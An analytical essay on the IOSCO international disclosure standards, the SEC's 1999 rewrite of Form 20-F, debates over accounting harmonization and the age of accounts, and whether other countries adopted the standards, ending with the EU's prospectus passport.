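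Countries disagreed about accounting partly because they used accounts for different purposes. The SEC's *International Accounting Standards* (2000), a consultation paper, explains that some countries had designed their rules mainly for private creditors, others for tax authorities or central planners, and the United States for investors. Regulators could compromise more easily on whether the threshold for naming shareholders should be 5% or 10% than on how to measure profit.

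Many companies and their advisers thought accounting was the more urgent problem. All fifteen comment letters on the SEC's 1999 proposal to adopt the common items supported greater harmonization, and several placed "even greater importance" on harmonizing accounting. The law firm Shearman & Sterling (1999) wrote that after finishing its home accounts, a foreign company needed more time and money to reconcile them to American rules, and could miss the chance to sell shares while it did so. The SEC kept the reconciliation requirement in 1999 and did not drop it for companies using international standards until 2007. Some foreign companies had told the SEC that they stayed out of the United States because they did not want to follow accounting rules they had not helped to write.

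IOSCO worked with the London-based International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC) rather than write its own accounting standards. In 1993 it sent the IASC a list of what a reasonably complete set of standards should contain. In 1994 it reviewed the existing standards and sorted the problems into three classes. The IASC had to solve some before IOSCO would consider endorsing the standards. It could leave others unsolved, although individual countries might then impose their own treatment. The rest were improvements that could wait. The two organizations agreed on a work programme in 1995. IOSCO's representatives then attended IASC meetings without a vote, and its working party and members sent more than 700 pages of comments.

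The SEC had set three conditions for accepting the results: the standards had to be comprehensive, they had to be of high quality, and companies and auditors had to be able to interpret and apply them rigorously. By early 2000 it still had doubts about the third. Companies in developed markets had made little direct use of the standards. A former IASC secretary-general had surveyed 125 companies and found that a number of them did not comply, and some auditors had failed to report this properly.

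IOSCO endorsed 30 of the standards in Sydney in May 2000. Financial Regulation International's *Breakthrough on global accounting standards* reported that the negotiations had been "delicate and difficult" and that the previous year's conference in Lisbon had failed to reach the same result. In IOSCO's *A Resolution on IASC Standards* (2000), members recommended that regulators accept accounts prepared under the 30 standards from foreign companies, but with "supplemental treatments" where a country still had a substantive concern. A country could ask for three kinds of supplement:

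- **Reconciliation:** The company recalculates certain figures under another method and shows the difference.
- **Disclosure:** The company gives more detail, either in the accounts or in their footnotes.
- **Interpretation:** The company uses the option or reading that the country specifies, where a standard offers a choice or is unclear.

In exceptional cases, a country could also waive part of a standard, for example because it conflicted with national law. A company that used the waiver could no longer say that it followed the international standards, and other countries might reject its accounts.

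IOSCO started its assessment with more than 850 issues. By the end, at least one country expected to require reconciliation on about 20 issues, extra disclosure on about 50 and interpretation on about 50, and to allow waivers on four. Six of the 30 standards had no outstanding issues, and another six had only one each. No company would face all of these requirements, because each country had its own concerns and many of the issues would not affect a given business. But a company selling shares in several countries could have to produce several sets of adjustments.

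Carsberg, the IASC's secretary general, saw the prospect of "a major step forward" from the existing requirement that companies provide an almost complete reconciliation. That seems fair if regulators limited their demands to the issues on the list. The resolution recommended this limit but could not enforce it.

### What belongs in an annex

Part II probably made agreement possible in 1998. In January 1997, the United States had adopted rules on market risk, which the common list left out. Without an annex, the SEC would have had to give up a rule less than two years old or persuade everyone else to accept it. The annex let it endorse the list and still require market risk disclosures and special information from banks and insurers, as a press release confirmed (SEC, 1999). Separating accounting also saved time. If the core items had waited for the accounting standards, they would have come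 at least 20 months later, still with more than 120 reservations.

The drawback was that any country could keep adding requirements. Hicks thought this national tailoring could be extensive. According to Part II, EU countries could impose "any special condition" on a listing if they considered it appropriate for protecting investors and told the applicant about it. A company could not tell from such an entry what to prepare.

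The accounting endorsement is in some ways a better model for an annex than Part II. The regulators tied most supplements to a particular paragraph or problem, classified them by what the company would have to do, and asked the IASC to work on the remaining concerns. IOSCO also planned to survey its members by the end of 2001 so that it could see which differences had disappeared. Part II has no similar plan for moving matters into the core items or deleting them.

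A drafter should use an annex for requirements that a company can answer on an extra page without changing the core document. Responsibility statements, cover-page warnings and industry data qualify. So do new topics on which countries are still working out their rules, as they were with market risk. Each entry should include the country, the full requirement, its date and the companies it affects. A citation to a national rule is not enough, because a foreign company's staff may not read the language.

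An annex should not change the meaning of the core items. If one country counts only the top five executives as senior managers and another counts thirty, companies will give different answers under the same heading, and readers may not notice. The core should define the term or, if the drafters cannot agree on a definition, at least require each company to state which one it used.

A country also should not use its annex to alter a core item. Wolff describes how Singapore's stock exchange both added to the standards and altered them when it adopted them. It asked companies to discuss their financial prospects, which the core text expressly allowed, but it also cut the required financial history from five years to three. The addition left the common document intact, but a company that gave only three years of history would have had a document that failed the common standard elsewhere. Sweden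 raised a different problem in IOSCO's May 2000 survey, saying it would still need more information on topics that the core items already covered. If several countries need more information on the same core item, that item is probably too weak, and the drafters should reopen it.

Methods of measurement are the hardest case. A common document is much less useful if companies calculate its main figures differently, so the core should specify the method wherever possible. In 1998 the regulators could not agree on accounting methods, and a list without them was better than no list. Where regulators cannot agree, the core should require companies to name the method they used, and any country that wants another method should ask for a reconciliation so that readers can see how much the choice changes the figures.

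The rules on omitting information should be split between the core and the national annexes in a similar way. Countries can keep their own grounds for secrecy in their annexes, since their laws on defence, privacy and trade secrets differ. The core should require the company to mark each omission and give the general reason for it, unless even that would reveal the secret.

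## Writing the standards into US law: the 1999 rewrite of Form 20-F

The IOSCO standards had no legal effect in the United States until the SEC wrote them into its own rules. The SEC proposed the change in February 1999 and took comments into the summer. It adopted a new Form 20-F on September 28, 1999, which took effect on September 30, 2000.

The SEC received 15 comment letters. Its web page *Comments on Proposed Rule* lists eight submissions from seven senders: three American law firms, an accounting firm, a group of investment analysts, an environmental group, and a federation of European stock exchanges that wrote twice. Investors' organizations liked the proposal, and the three law firms mostly did not. At the end of April, the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore (1999) pointed out that no foreign company had yet commented. The proposal had come out while those companies were busy with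 their 1998 annual reports. The firm asked for a second comment round, but the SEC did not hold one. In the published letters, mainly American lawyers and accountants represent the companies that would have to fill in the form.

### From the old items to the new

The SEC replaced Items 1 to 14 of the old form, except Item 9A, with ten items that follow IOSCO's order and wording. It kept the old requirements that the IOSCO standards did not cover. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen (1999) asked for a table showing where each old requirement had gone. The SEC did not publish one, but readers can reconstruct most of it from the final rule, in which the SEC had to update every reference to Form 20-F in its other forms.

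| Subject | Old item | New item |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 4.A to 4.C |
| Property | 2 | 4.D |
| Legal proceedings | 3 | 8.A.7 |
| Major shareholders | 4 | 7.A |
| Share prices and markets | 5 | 9.A.4 |
| Exchange controls | 6 | 10.D |
| Taxes | 7 | 10.E |
| Selected financial figures | 8 | 3.A |
| Management's discussion of results | 9 | 5 |
| Market risk | 9A | 11 |
| Directors and officers | 10 | 6.A |
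| Pay and share options | 11 and 12 | 6.B and 6.E |
| Managers' dealings with the company | 13 | 7.B |
| Description of securities | 14 | 10.A and 10.B for shares, 12 for bonds and others |
| Defaults on debt and missed dividends | 15 | 13 |
| Changes to investors' rights | 16 | 14 |
| Financial statements | 17 and 18 | 17 and 18 |
| Exhibits | 19 | 19 |

The SEC's explanation of the final rule gives 12 and 13 as the new item numbers for defaults and changes to investors' rights. In the form itself, the numbers are 13 and 14, because Item 12 describes securities other than shares.

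Some of the new items had no counterpart in the old form. The timetable of an offer, the use of the money raised and the plan for selling the shares matter only when a company is selling securities, and the SEC had kept such questions in Regulation S-K, its rulebook for domestic companies. It considered leaving them there or moving them into the separate offering forms, but put all ten items in Form 20-F so that a foreign company could find and recognize the whole common list in one place.

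Items 17 and 18 required foreign companies to reconcile their accounts to American accounting rules, which companies found the most expensive part of the form. The SEC shortened Item 18, which mostly repeated Item 17, but did not change what either item required.

### Whether to require the new form, and when

IOSCO had allowed regulators to keep their old rules and offer the standards as an alternative. The law firms Cravath, Swaine & Moore and Shearman & Sterling wanted the SEC to do that. The SEC had already considered one version of this, in which only companies entering several foreign markets could choose the standards. In its February proposal, the SEC explained that a company would then have to declare its plans at the start and might face delays if they changed.

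Shearman & Sterling agreed that this would be too complicated, and suggested dropping the condition so that any foreign company could use either form for any reason. If companies chose the new one, the SEC would have good evidence that it saved them money.

The SEC replied that any choice would make its system more complex. That is a weak answer, since a choice between two forms is easy to explain and administer. The people who would read the forms had a better argument. AIMR (1999), the group of investment analysts, wanted every foreign company to answer the full list, because partial adoption would defeat the purpose of a uniform standard. With two forms, an investor comparing two foreign steelmakers might find that one named its 5% shareholders and the other only its 10% shareholders. The Federation of European Stock Exchanges, which represented exchanges in all 15 EU countries and several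 others, also thought a choice would cause confusion. Shearman & Sterling's test would have measured what companies preferred, but investors get much of the benefit of comparable documents.

The law firms also objected to the United States going first. Cravath, Swaine & Moore wanted the SEC to wait until the other significant markets had made the standards their only requirement, without material changes. Sullivan & Cromwell (1999) thought it would be ironic if the United States, which already had a reputation for the strictest disclosure, tightened its rules to match a standard no other major market had adopted.

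The SEC had some evidence that others would adopt the standards too. The London Stock Exchange had told the SEC that it was already willing to accept documents based on them and would soon write this into its listing rules. The SEC also understood that Argentina, Italy and Mexico had adopted the standards for domestic companies, and it argued that its own example would encourage other regulators. Podesta (1999), writing for the trade association of American investment funds, which held over $500 billion in foreign securities, urged the SEC to press all IOSCO members to adopt the standards.

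The SEC was probably right to act, because no regulator would have moved if each had waited for the rest. But the law firms were right that if other countries did not follow, a foreign company in the United States would have a longer form to fill in and no saving elsewhere. The SEC said the year's delay would give it time to confirm that the standards had international support, but it did not make the start date depend on that support. It could have named a few large markets and had the new form take effect once most of them accepted the common items.

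Shearman & Sterling also asked the SEC, if it insisted on the new form, to exempt companies that were already reporting, because many had entered the American market in reliance on concessions in the old one. The SEC refused, saying the new form was not much more work. That did not address the complaint about fairness. Still, an exemption would have left over 1,100 companies on the old form, and investors would have seen little benefit for years.

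It is hard to tell how much extra work the new form involved. Cravath, Swaine & Moore listed more than a dozen requirements that it thought went beyond the existing rules for both foreign and American companies, including disclosure of recent takeover offers, factory capacity and the number of temporary employees. Two other law firms, Rogers & Wells and Cleary Gottlieb, told the SEC that the old and new forms required broadly comparable information.

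The SEC's own estimates of the hours required are too inconsistent to help. In September it called its February estimate of 1,995 hours inaccurate and replaced it with 451 hours a year, plus a one-time 30 hours for a company to learn and implement the new requirements. But the official box at the top of the form gave 1,991 hours when the SEC published corrections in 2001.

Instead of an exemption, the SEC gave companies time:

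- A company that filed Form F-1, or registered on Form 20-F, had to use the new version from September 30, 2000.
- Annual reports changed for financial years that ended on or after that date. A company with a December year-end therefore had until June 30, 2001 to file its first one.
- Companies that used Forms F-2 and F-3, which draw on the annual report, changed over only after their first new one was due.

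### Keeping IOSCO's wording

The SEC copied IOSCO's text almost word for word and put its own explanations in separate instructions underneath, so that foreign companies would recognize the form as the American version of a text they might also encounter in other countries. As a result, Form 20-F uses "financial year" where American rules use "fiscal year", with a note that the two mean the same. It also includes Item 10.I, a statement that some countries require certain information about subsidiaries, followed by an instruction that the United States does not require it.

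American lawyers tend to assume that new words create a new duty. One commenter asked the SEC to identify every requirement that had changed in wording but not in meaning. The SEC said it could not find every example, but it clarified several, including Item 5, which meant essentially the same as old Item 9. Arthur Andersen found three phrases for dates in Item 8 alone: the time of the offering, the date of the document, and the time when the company files it. The SEC defined the first as the time when it declares a registration statement effective, which is when the company may complete its sales.

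Elsewhere it used instructions to fit the common text to American practice:

- **Bankers and lawyers:** Item 1 asks for the names of the company's main bankers and legal advisers. Sullivan & Cromwell wanted to know which bankers this meant, and whether a named adviser could become liable for the document. The SEC decided that a company need give the names only if another country required them, and that being named would not by itself create liability as an expert or a seller.
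- **The timetable:** Item 2 asks for the dates of the offer. In a typical American sale these depend on the state of the market, so the SEC said it would accept a brief account of the order of events.
- **Underwriters' addresses:** Underwriters are the banks that sell an offering. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the SEC had not asked for their addresses since 1942, and the full group is often unknown until the company sets the price. The SEC settled for the addresses of the lead banks.

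In each case the common text stayed the same, but companies had to do less in the United States than it suggested. A company that used the same document in another country could not assume that the regulator there would read the item as narrowly.

The SEC narrowed some of IOSCO's text but kept its broad definition of a beneficial owner. That definition includes anyone who receives the economic benefit of a share, whereas the rule for American companies covered only people who could vote or sell it. Sullivan & Cromwell described a founder's widow who receives the dividends on more than 5% of a family company's shares but has no say in voting or selling them. A foreign company would have to name her under IOSCO's definition, but an American company would not.

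The SEC was also reluctant to improve the text. Chan-Fishel (1999), of Friends of the Earth, pointed out that Item 4 asks about environmental issues that may affect a company's "utilization" of its property. The wording left unclear whether this covered the cost of cleaning up pollution elsewhere, or problems that would arise only when the company sold a site. The SEC adopted the sentence unchanged.

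Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out that many of its comments were really about the IOSCO standards, which their drafters had finished months earlier. By 1999 the SEC could deal with a bad phrase only by adding an instruction or by departing from a text that other countries had also endorsed. The firm suggested that in future the SEC publish a nearly final international draft, with its own plan for adopting it, while changes were still possible. Doing this for the IOSCO standards would have added a few months to a project that had already taken more than a decade.

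The SEC put IOSCO's words into American securities law but did not agree to accept anyone else's interpretation of them. It would interpret and enforce the items like its other rules. There was still no mutual recognition, and the SEC conducted its own reviews as before. In the SEC's press release on the adoption (1999), Brian Lane, one of its directors, called the standards "a good first step" towards a framework for an international passport. Sullivan & Cromwell thought a passport holder would "still need a special U.S. visa", meaning mainly the reconciliation of accounts.

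### Annual reports and bonds

IOSCO had written its list for a company selling or first listing shares. The SEC applied it to all types of securities and to annual reports, because companies already used Form 20-F for both. If the SEC had kept to IOSCO's limits, it would have needed to maintain a second list for everything else.

Cravath, Swaine & Moore blamed much of the irrelevant disclosure on this decision. A company selling ordinary bonds would have to give five years of dividends, and a company with the highest credit rating would have to write a risk factors section every year. The firm knew of no other IOSCO member that planned to extend the standards in this way. AIMR supported the extension because it thought that bond buyers need much the same information as share buyers but weigh it differently, and that companies would exploit any gap between the two sets of rules.

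The SEC used instructions to remove the items that made least sense for each type of filing. An annual report omits the advisers, the offering timetable, the use of the money raised and most of Item 9, but adds two items, on defaults and on changes to investors' rights. A company registering bonds omits the details of its share capital and answers Item 12 on the debt's interest, repayment and security.

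The SEC kept risk factors in the annual report. It had proposed an instruction limiting that report to the most significant risk factors, but dropped the instruction after a commenter called it confusing. The SEC reasoned that risk factors in any document should concentrate on the most significant risks. It did add an instruction that risk factors should be concise and explain clearly how each risk affects the company or its securities.

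With this extension, investors in the United States would get answers to most of the same questions every year, not only at the time of a sale.

The new items did not apply to American companies. Cravath, Swaine & Moore suggested letting them use the IOSCO list if they wanted a single document for use worldwide. AIMR supported the proposal only on condition that the SEC never allowed this, because it considered the list much weaker than the domestic rules. Cravath complained that the list was stricter than the domestic rules. Both could be right, because Cravath was counting individual questions that American companies did not have to answer, while AIMR was judging the two sets of requirements as a whole.

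### Which requirements became stricter

Cravath, Swaine & Moore opposed lowering the threshold for naming shareholders from 10% to 5%. The firm argued that some countries had long traditions of confidentiality, that some wealthy families had reason to fear for their safety, and that a company with bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, might not know who its owners were. It proposed that companies be allowed to give a general description of private individuals who did not work for them instead of naming them. But the European exchanges reported that most of their markets already used a threshold of 5% or less, although EU law required only 10%. Most commenters who mentioned the change supported it, and the SEC made no exception for private individuals.

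Under the old form, a company could report its managers' shares as a single total. The new form required each person's holding. After several objections, the SEC let a company state only that a manager held less than 1%, as American companies could, unless it had already published the exact number. In a large company, this exception covers most managers. If a company has 200 million shares worth $50 each, a manager with 1.5 million shares owns 0.75%, so the company can leave out the exact number even though the holding is worth $75 million.

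The change to the rules on related party transactions, such as a loan to a director or a contract with a director's family firm, received less attention but may have mattered more. Previously a foreign company had to report such dealings only if it had already disclosed them to its shareholders or the public, so a company that could legally keep a contract with its chairman secret at home could do the same in the United States. The new Item 7 removed this limit. Sullivan & Cromwell predicted that some managers and shareholders would find the new requirement an unacceptable intrusion and avoid the American market. The SEC did not answer this objection in its explanation of the item. Its one concession was to let banks state that their loans to insiders were on ordinary terms instead of listing each one.

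The SEC also made two changes in the rewrite that did not come from IOSCO. Foreign companies had to file more of the exhibits that American companies filed, such as agreements with bondholders. And when a company worked out whether US residents held more than half of its shares, it now had to check whether the banks and brokers in its share register were holding shares for US customers. After complaints about the cost, the SEC limited this check to banks and brokers in the United States, the company's home country and its main trading market.

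### When a company's accounts become too old

The most contested change was the cut in the maximum age of audited accounts from 18 months to 15. Companies also needed interim accounts from nine months after the year-end, instead of ten. In the speech *International Reporting Issues*, an SEC deputy chief accountant noted that the annual report on Form 20-F was still due six months after the year-end (Olinger, 1999). A company could therefore meet its annual deadline and still be unable to sell shares for part of the spring.

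Suppose a manufacturer with shares listed at home wants to sell new shares in the United States for the first time. It publishes accounts every six months, and its latest audited accounts are for the year ended December 31, 1999. It files Form F-1 in October 2000. If it had filed before September 30, it could have continued under the old rule. The 15-month limit applies to the age of the accounts on the day the SEC declares the registration statement effective.

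| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Last day when the audited 1999 accounts are enough by themselves | October 31, 2000 | September 30, 2000 |
| Last day when the company can use them with newer unaudited accounts | June 30, 2001 | March 31, 2001 |
| Annual report for 2000 due, if the company already reports to the SEC | June 30, 2001 | June 30, 2001 |

In October 2000, the manufacturer must add accounts for at least the six months to June 30, 2000. These can be unaudited, but they must include the American accounting information. If that information is not ready, it must wait. Under the old rule, it would have had until the end of October to add these accounts.

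Suppose it does have the half-year accounts, but share prices fall and it postpones the sale until the spring. On April 1, 2001, its 1999 accounts become too old. By then its auditors at home have finished the 2000 accounts, but the reconciliation to American rules takes until May 20. From April 1 to May 20 the manufacturer cannot sell its shares to the American public, even though investors at home can already read its 2000 results. Lawyers called this gap a "blackout period".

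The new rule could close the market for at most three months longer than the old one, which from July 1 also required audited accounts for 2000. In this example, the manufacturer loses only April. The old rule also required some accounts no more than ten months old, and the manufacturer's half-year accounts would have passed that limit on April 30, so it would have had to stop in May under either rule. A company with unaudited figures to September 30, 2000 or later could have continued until June 30 under the old rule, so it would lose more time under the new one.

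The gap could recur every year. Shearman & Sterling was particularly concerned about shelf registration, in which a company registers securities once and sells them in portions when prices are good. The SEC had relaxed the old rule in 1993 so companies could do this without interruption, and the firm saw no evidence that anyone had abused the change. Form F-3 had a longer transition, so a company with a December year-end that used it would not face its first spring gap under the new rule until 2002.

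Arthur Andersen suspected that the 15-month limit assumed a company could use its home accounts without reconciling them. IOSCO had no reason to allow time for a reconciliation that most countries did not require. The SEC adopted the common limit but kept its own reconciliation requirement, so the limit was harder to meet in the United States than in a country that accepted the home accounts. Cravath, Swaine & Moore argued that regulators should agree on the content of accounts before agreeing on their age. Arthur Andersen and Sullivan & Cromwell both suggested a limit of 17 months, although Sullivan & Cromwell would have preferred no change.

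The SEC replied that 15 months was enough time to prepare the reconciliation, that the work varied greatly from company to company, and that most companies could choose when to sell. AIMR thought even the new limit was too long, because a company's finances could deteriorate badly in 12 to 15 months. Arthur Andersen also asked why someone buying a new share should have more recent accounts than someone buying an existing one on the exchange. The SEC had separately proposed to make the annual report due a month earlier, which would have reduced both this difference in the age of the accounts and the longest possible gap.

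The SEC made a concession for some continuous offerings. It kept the old age limits of 18 months for audited accounts and 12 months for interim ones when existing shareholders exercised rights to buy new shares, investors reinvested dividends in shares, or holders converted bonds or exercised warrants. Ordinary sales from a shelf registration did not qualify.

A company that was not yet public anywhere faced a stricter requirement that its audited accounts be no more than 12 months old when it filed. The SEC expected this to affect very few companies, and it offered to waive the requirement if no other country imposed it and meeting it would be impracticable or cause undue hardship.

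### The corrections of 2001

In June 2001, about nine months after the new form took effect, the SEC published technical corrections. According to the SEC's *International Disclosure Standards; Correction*, the corrections reflected long-standing practice and changed no requirements, so the SEC did not invite comments first.

Some of the corrections fixed simple errors. Forms F-2 and F-3, for example, had referred companies to "Item 10 (The Offer and Listing)", which is actually Item 9. Another correction restored a practice that was lost when the SEC adopted IOSCO's text. Item 8 requires three years of audited accounts, but since 1994 the SEC had accepted two years of income and cash flow statements from foreign companies that used American accounting. The corrected form allowed this again for a company's first registration.

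The correction on part-year audits did more than fix a slip. An instruction in the 1999 form had said that companies could meet the 15-month limit with audited accounts for less than a full year. If the manufacturer in the example had had its accounts audited for the six months to June 30, 2000, it could have argued that its audited accounts were only nine months old at the end of March 2001, and continued selling through the spring. The SEC deleted the instruction because it "incorrectly implies" that such accounts were enough. Yet in its February 1999 proposal, the SEC had recommended auditing accounts to a more recent date as one of two ways to avoid a blackout. The correction left only the other way, finishing the annual accounts early. Part-year audits still counted towards the 12-month limit for companies that were not yet public anywhere.

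## Checking whether other countries followed, and whether the forms stayed alike

The SEC adopted the IOSCO standards early, partly because it hoped other regulators would do the same. Over the next two years, IOSCO and then Wolff checked whether they had. IOSCO asked the regulators that had written the standards, and nearly all said they accepted them or soon would. Wolff read the published rules and found much less acceptance than the regulators had reported.

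### What the regulators reported in 2000

In November 1999 the working party that had drafted the standards sent its 17 members a short questionnaire about what each had done with them. All 17 replied, and IOSCO published the results in May 2000. Sixteen members either already accepted documents based on the standards from foreign companies or had taken steps so that they could during 2000.

| What the member reported | Members |
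|---|---|
| It had changed its laws or rules | Italy, Mexico, Spain, United Kingdom |
| It had changed them, with effect later in 2000 | France, United States |
| It would accept the documents without a change, by using its discretion or other means | Australia, Belgium, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Switzerland |
| It planned new rules during 2000 and would consider using its discretion until then | Ontario, Quebec |
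| It would need more information on the same topics | Sweden |

Only six of the 16 had changed a rule, and four of those had changes already in force. Mexico required companies to use the standards, Spain and the United Kingdom let companies choose whether to use them, and Italy had revised its listing rules to match the standards without mentioning them. Ontario and Quebec were so far only willing to consider individual cases.

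The working party also asked about domestic companies, which the standards were not meant to cover. Italy and Mexico required their own companies to meet the standards, and eight other members would let theirs do so, some with conditions. On paper, more than half of the members had gone further than IOSCO recommended.

The questionnaire recorded intentions better than results. Each regulator ticked one of four boxes to show whether it had changed its rules, was changing them, already permitted the standards without a rule change, or was doing something else. A regulator with wide discretion could truthfully tick the third box without having seen a document based on the standards. IOSCO did not ask how many companies had used the standards, whether any regulator had turned a document down, or what each country added to the ten items. Only 17 of the organization's roughly 160 members were reporting,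 and they had spent a decade building the project they were reporting on.

### What the published rules showed

Wolff looked at 20 IOSCO members, a sample he admitted was not scientific. It included most of the regulators in the survey and several others, such as those of Singapore, Argentina, Israel, India and Taiwan. He wrote to a number of regulators and exchanges, mostly between November 2000 and January 2001, and compared what they had told him or IOSCO with their published rules. For Spain he relied on the survey alone.

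He paid particular attention to stock exchanges because in many countries the exchange, rather than the securities commission, sets the disclosure rules for companies that list. The commission belonged to IOSCO but could not always change the rules itself. In Britain, separate Treasury regulations governed public offers of unlisted shares. A company making such an offer got no special treatment for following the IOSCO standards, and the Treasury, which was not an IOSCO member, had no obvious reason to change that.

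| Jurisdiction | Answer in IOSCO's survey | What Wolff found by early 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| France | Rules changed, with effect during 2000 | A proposal going out for comment, with adoption expected in 2001 |
| Ontario | New rules planned for 2000 | Not implemented |
| Switzerland | Accepted already, with rule changes planned for 2000 | Rule changes expected in 2001 |
| Germany | Accepted without a rule change | No mention in the rules, but an informal statement that such a prospectus should generally be enough |
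| Japan | Accepted by discretion, with the local forms brought closer to the standards | Accepted, but in Japanese and in the Japanese format |
| Australia and Hong Kong | Accepted without a rule change | No published sign of acceptance |

France, Ontario and Switzerland had missed their dates. The other answers may all have been accurate, but a company could not have confirmed them from the rules.

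Wolff called the record "mixed at best" and saw no trend towards "clear, formal and speedy adoption". He wrote that the United States, Singapore, Italy, Mexico, Argentina, Spain and the United Kingdom had adopted or accepted the standards by changing their rules. Argentina had applied them to foreign companies and expected to extend them to its own in about a year. The SEC had therefore been premature in 1999 when it listed Argentina among the countries that had adopted them for domestic use. Israel and Taiwan had not adopted them. India did not allow foreign companies to sell or list shares, so it had no foreign offerings or listings to apply them to.

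The two inquiries reached different conclusions mainly because IOSCO asked whether a regulator would accept a document, while Wolff asked whether a company could find that out and rely on it. He pointed out that companies would not know of some regulators' positions unless they had read IOSCO's "somewhat obscure" report. A regulator's informal acceptance might also give little protection if an investor later sued because the prospectus lacked something that local law required. Wolff's question is more useful to a company about to spend a great deal on an offering.

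His test is somewhat hard on countries like Germany. The German authority thought its own requirements did not exceed IOSCO's, so a company that answered IOSCO's whole list would also satisfy them. A new rule there would have made companies more certain of acceptance without changing what they had to write. Neither inquiry counted the documents that companies had used in more than one country, which would have been the most direct test.

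Countries that formally adopted the standards could still have different requirements. In Britain, the Financial Services Authority, which took over admitting companies to listing from the London Stock Exchange in May 2000, excused foreign companies that used the standards from eight paragraphs of the listing rules. The other paragraphs still applied, including the 3% threshold for naming shareholders, so a company could have to name a 4% shareholder in its London document but not in its American one.

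Singapore's exchange attached the entire IOSCO text to its listing rules in March 2000, for both foreign and domestic companies, but required a shorter financial history and added a question about prospects. In a yes-or-no survey, both Singapore and the United Kingdom would count as complete successes.

### Hicks's case against the passport

Hicks assessed the common items in a lecture at Cambridge in March 2001, published the following year. He thought they had "much to recommend" them. If every country adopted them in full, he expected them to cut companies' costs, remove one way for regulators to compete by lowering standards, and give emerging markets a model for their own laws. But he argued that they had to be compulsory to work, since a company with a choice could keep using the older and usually less demanding rules. He also gave four reasons why common items would not produce a passport.

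Each host country could still add its own requirements. Most countries also kept different rules for domestic companies, so it became easier for an investor to compare two foreign companies, but not to compare a foreign company with a domestic competitor.

Hicks relied here on the Rogers & Wells warning that separate reviews would make the common standards diverge. He described the firm as a critic of the proposal, but it had few objections to the items themselves. According to the SEC, the firm's comment letter was a February 1999 memorandum to clients, in which it also described the old and new forms as broadly comparable.

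Nobody could settle a dispute about what an item meant. Two years earlier, Cravath, Swaine & Moore had pointed out to the SEC that the standards ask for information about "directors and senior management", but some countries have two boards for each company and no category of "officers" in the American sense. Regulators could read the same words and expect disclosures about quite different groups of people. The firm thought "related party" and "significant influence" left similar room for disagreement.

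The IOSCO standards did not change each country's rules on marketing an offering, so a company could have its document approved everywhere and still be unable to use it in the same way. Under American law, a company could not advertise an offering before filing with the SEC. During the SEC's review it could make offers orally, but in writing it could generally use only the preliminary prospectus. In Deutsche Telekom's European offerings, France, Germany and Italy allowed marketing before the company had published a prospectus, but some other EU countries did not.

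Hicks's deeper objection was that written rules do not create a sound market. He drew on the law professor Bernard Black, who stressed enforcement by regulators and by accountants, banks, analysts and journalists with reputations to protect. Where enforcement was weak, even a complete prospectus might be unreliable. Hicks concluded that harmonized standards and mutual recognition were unrealistic and unwise until markets became more alike.

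That conclusion goes further than his evidence. Suppose a Chilean winemaker wanted to sell shares in New York, London and Singapore in 2001. Its answers to the ten items would supply most of the text for all three. The New York filing would also need market risk, more exhibits and accounts reconciled to American rules. The London filing would need the known 3% shareholders and anything else the listing rules there still required, and the Singapore filing would need the financial prospects. The winemaker could put nearly all of this in one document, since naming a few extra shareholders would do no harm in New York, but it might prefer to keep a forecast out of the American version for fear of lawsuits.

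It would then go through three reviews on three timetables, and each reviewer might ask for changes. Hicks was right that this is not a passport. But the winemaker would still have had to describe its vineyards, debts and directors only once, which is roughly what the SEC had promised with one basic document and some national tailoring. His objections on review, interpretation and sales rules are strong arguments against mutual recognition, but much weaker ones against common items, which save drafting work even if every regulator keeps its own procedures. Only national tailoring directly reduces that saving, by an amount that depends on how much each country adds.

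The argument about weak enforcement applies to any disclosure rule, whether or not countries share it. A country with poor enforcement would not get more reliable prospectuses by writing its own list of required disclosures.

Hicks misidentified the source of one piece of evidence for the passport. He cited a June 15, 1999 letter to the SEC as showing that the Forum of European Securities Commissions, a body of 17 regulators, supported the standards. The SEC's list of comments attributes the letter of that date to Paul Arlman, secretary general of the Federation of European Stock Exchanges, and the letter carries the federation's name. The two bodies have similar initials, but the difference matters because exchanges gain business when foreign companies can list more easily. The federation promised to help European regulators contribute to a passport, but in most countries exchanges could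 not commit those regulators to anything.

### Whether the standards saved money

The SEC had expected the standards to lower costs for foreign companies, give investors documents they could compare, and help American companies raise money abroad.

The SEC argued that the new form would cost little, since many foreign companies already gave the additional information, either because their home countries required it or because they could not sell shares without it. Lawyers whom its staff consulted added that buyers were already demanding more recent accounts than the rules required. If that was true, investors gained little new information from those companies, which weakened the SEC's claim that they would learn more, although they might find the information in a more predictable place.

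The SEC also said that the hours needed to complete Form 20-F might fall over time as more countries accepted the standards. It asked for comments on how the change would affect efficiency, competition and companies' ability to raise money, and received none.

No published study seems to isolate the effect of the 1999 change on cost or comparability, and such a study would be hard to do now. Most companies filed their first annual report on the new form in 2001, while technology shares were collapsing and companies were selling fewer new shares. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which added duties for foreign and domestic companies. European companies switched to international accounting standards in 2005. A simple comparison of costs or listings before and after the new form would include the effects of all these events.

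A better study would compare companies that changed forms at different times. A company whose financial year ended in August 2000 could still file on the old form, while one whose year ended on September 30 had to use the new one. Canadian companies under the mutual recognition system could serve as a comparison group because they did not use Form 20-F. A researcher could measure how much text each company's American report had in common with its prospectuses elsewhere, and whether the overlap grew after the change. Until someone does this, the claim of lower costs rests mostly on the reasonable assumption that one answer costs less to write than several.

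### The European Union's own passport

The European Union came closest to the passport that Hicks thought impossible. In May 2000 the Forum of European Securities Commissions proposed a regional version of the IOSCO plan, with a core document that would serve as a "European passport". The Prospectus Directive of 2003 gave the idea legal force and required the European Commission to base its detailed disclosure rules on international standards, IOSCO's in particular. An annex to the directive lists a summary and then ten headings that follow IOSCO's ten items in order, with slightly different wording.

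The directive went much further than IOSCO on review. Once the home regulator had approved a prospectus, the company could use it in any other member state after a notification, and the host regulator could not run its own approval procedure. If the prospectus was in a language commonly used in international finance, the host could require a translation only of the summary. Under this rule, Deutsche Telekom would not have needed full translations for Italy and Spain.

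Language had been a serious obstacle elsewhere too. In December 2000 France's highest administrative court struck down a rule that let foreign companies publish a prospectus in English with a French summary. The national regulator had made this concession without having the power to do so.

Hicks had expected the differences between countries to persist unless there were fewer securities regulators with less authority. The EU kept its national regulators and still achieved mutual recognition because, unlike IOSCO, it could pass binding law, stop host countries from adding their own reviews, and send disputes over the law's meaning to a common court. Its members had also shared prospectus rules for two decades. The European case supports Hicks on the need for an arbiter but suggests that the arbiter need not be a single regulator.

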